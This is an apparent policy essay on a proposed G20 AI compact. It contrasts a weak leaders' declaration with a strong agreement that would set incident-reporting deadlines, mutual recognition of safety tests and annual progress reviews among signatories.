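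An international agreement can achieve something without enforcement. The Bletchley Declaration had none, yet the summit helped AISI get access to models that no law would have given it. The weakness of this approach appeared later, when one request from Washington interrupted that access. Chatham House has warned that UN talks on AI risk sinking to the lowest common denominator because everyone has to agree, and G20 talks have the same problem. If Burnham insists on all 21 signatures, the member that wants least will largely decide what the Compact contains.

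### A weak outcome and a strong one

In a weak outcome, every leader would sign a short statement that humans must remain in control of AI. It would "welcome" AISI's standards without adopting them, let each country decide which models to cover, and set no dates for anything after the summit. Burnham could call the agreement historic even though it wouldn't require any company to change anything.

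The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued alongside the Carolina Principles, shows how easily an international agreement could end up without firm commitments. It asks governments to train workers for AI "on a voluntary basis" and sets no targets or deadlines. Its format, with a blank space for a signatory's name, could still be useful to Burnham. Countries can join a separate document one at a time, so a single member can't block it the way it could block a leaders' declaration, and the text could include firmer duties.

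A strong agreement would define the models it covers and give developers a fixed deadline, perhaps 72 hours, to report serious incidents to their own government, which would pass the reports to the other signatories. National institutes would accept one another's tests and repeat a sample of them. Each signatory would promise to pass any law it needed by a stated date, and the others would publish a review of its progress every year. A developer that refused to take part could lose access to government contracts in every signatory country.

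The agreement would reach most frontier research only if the United States were one of those countries, and Trump seems unlikely to accept all of these terms by next November. A version with a dozen or more committed countries is more plausible and, even without the United States, would be worth more than the one-page declaration. The simplest test of the final text will be whether it requires developers to do anything differently on Monday 29 November 2027, the day after the leaders leave.
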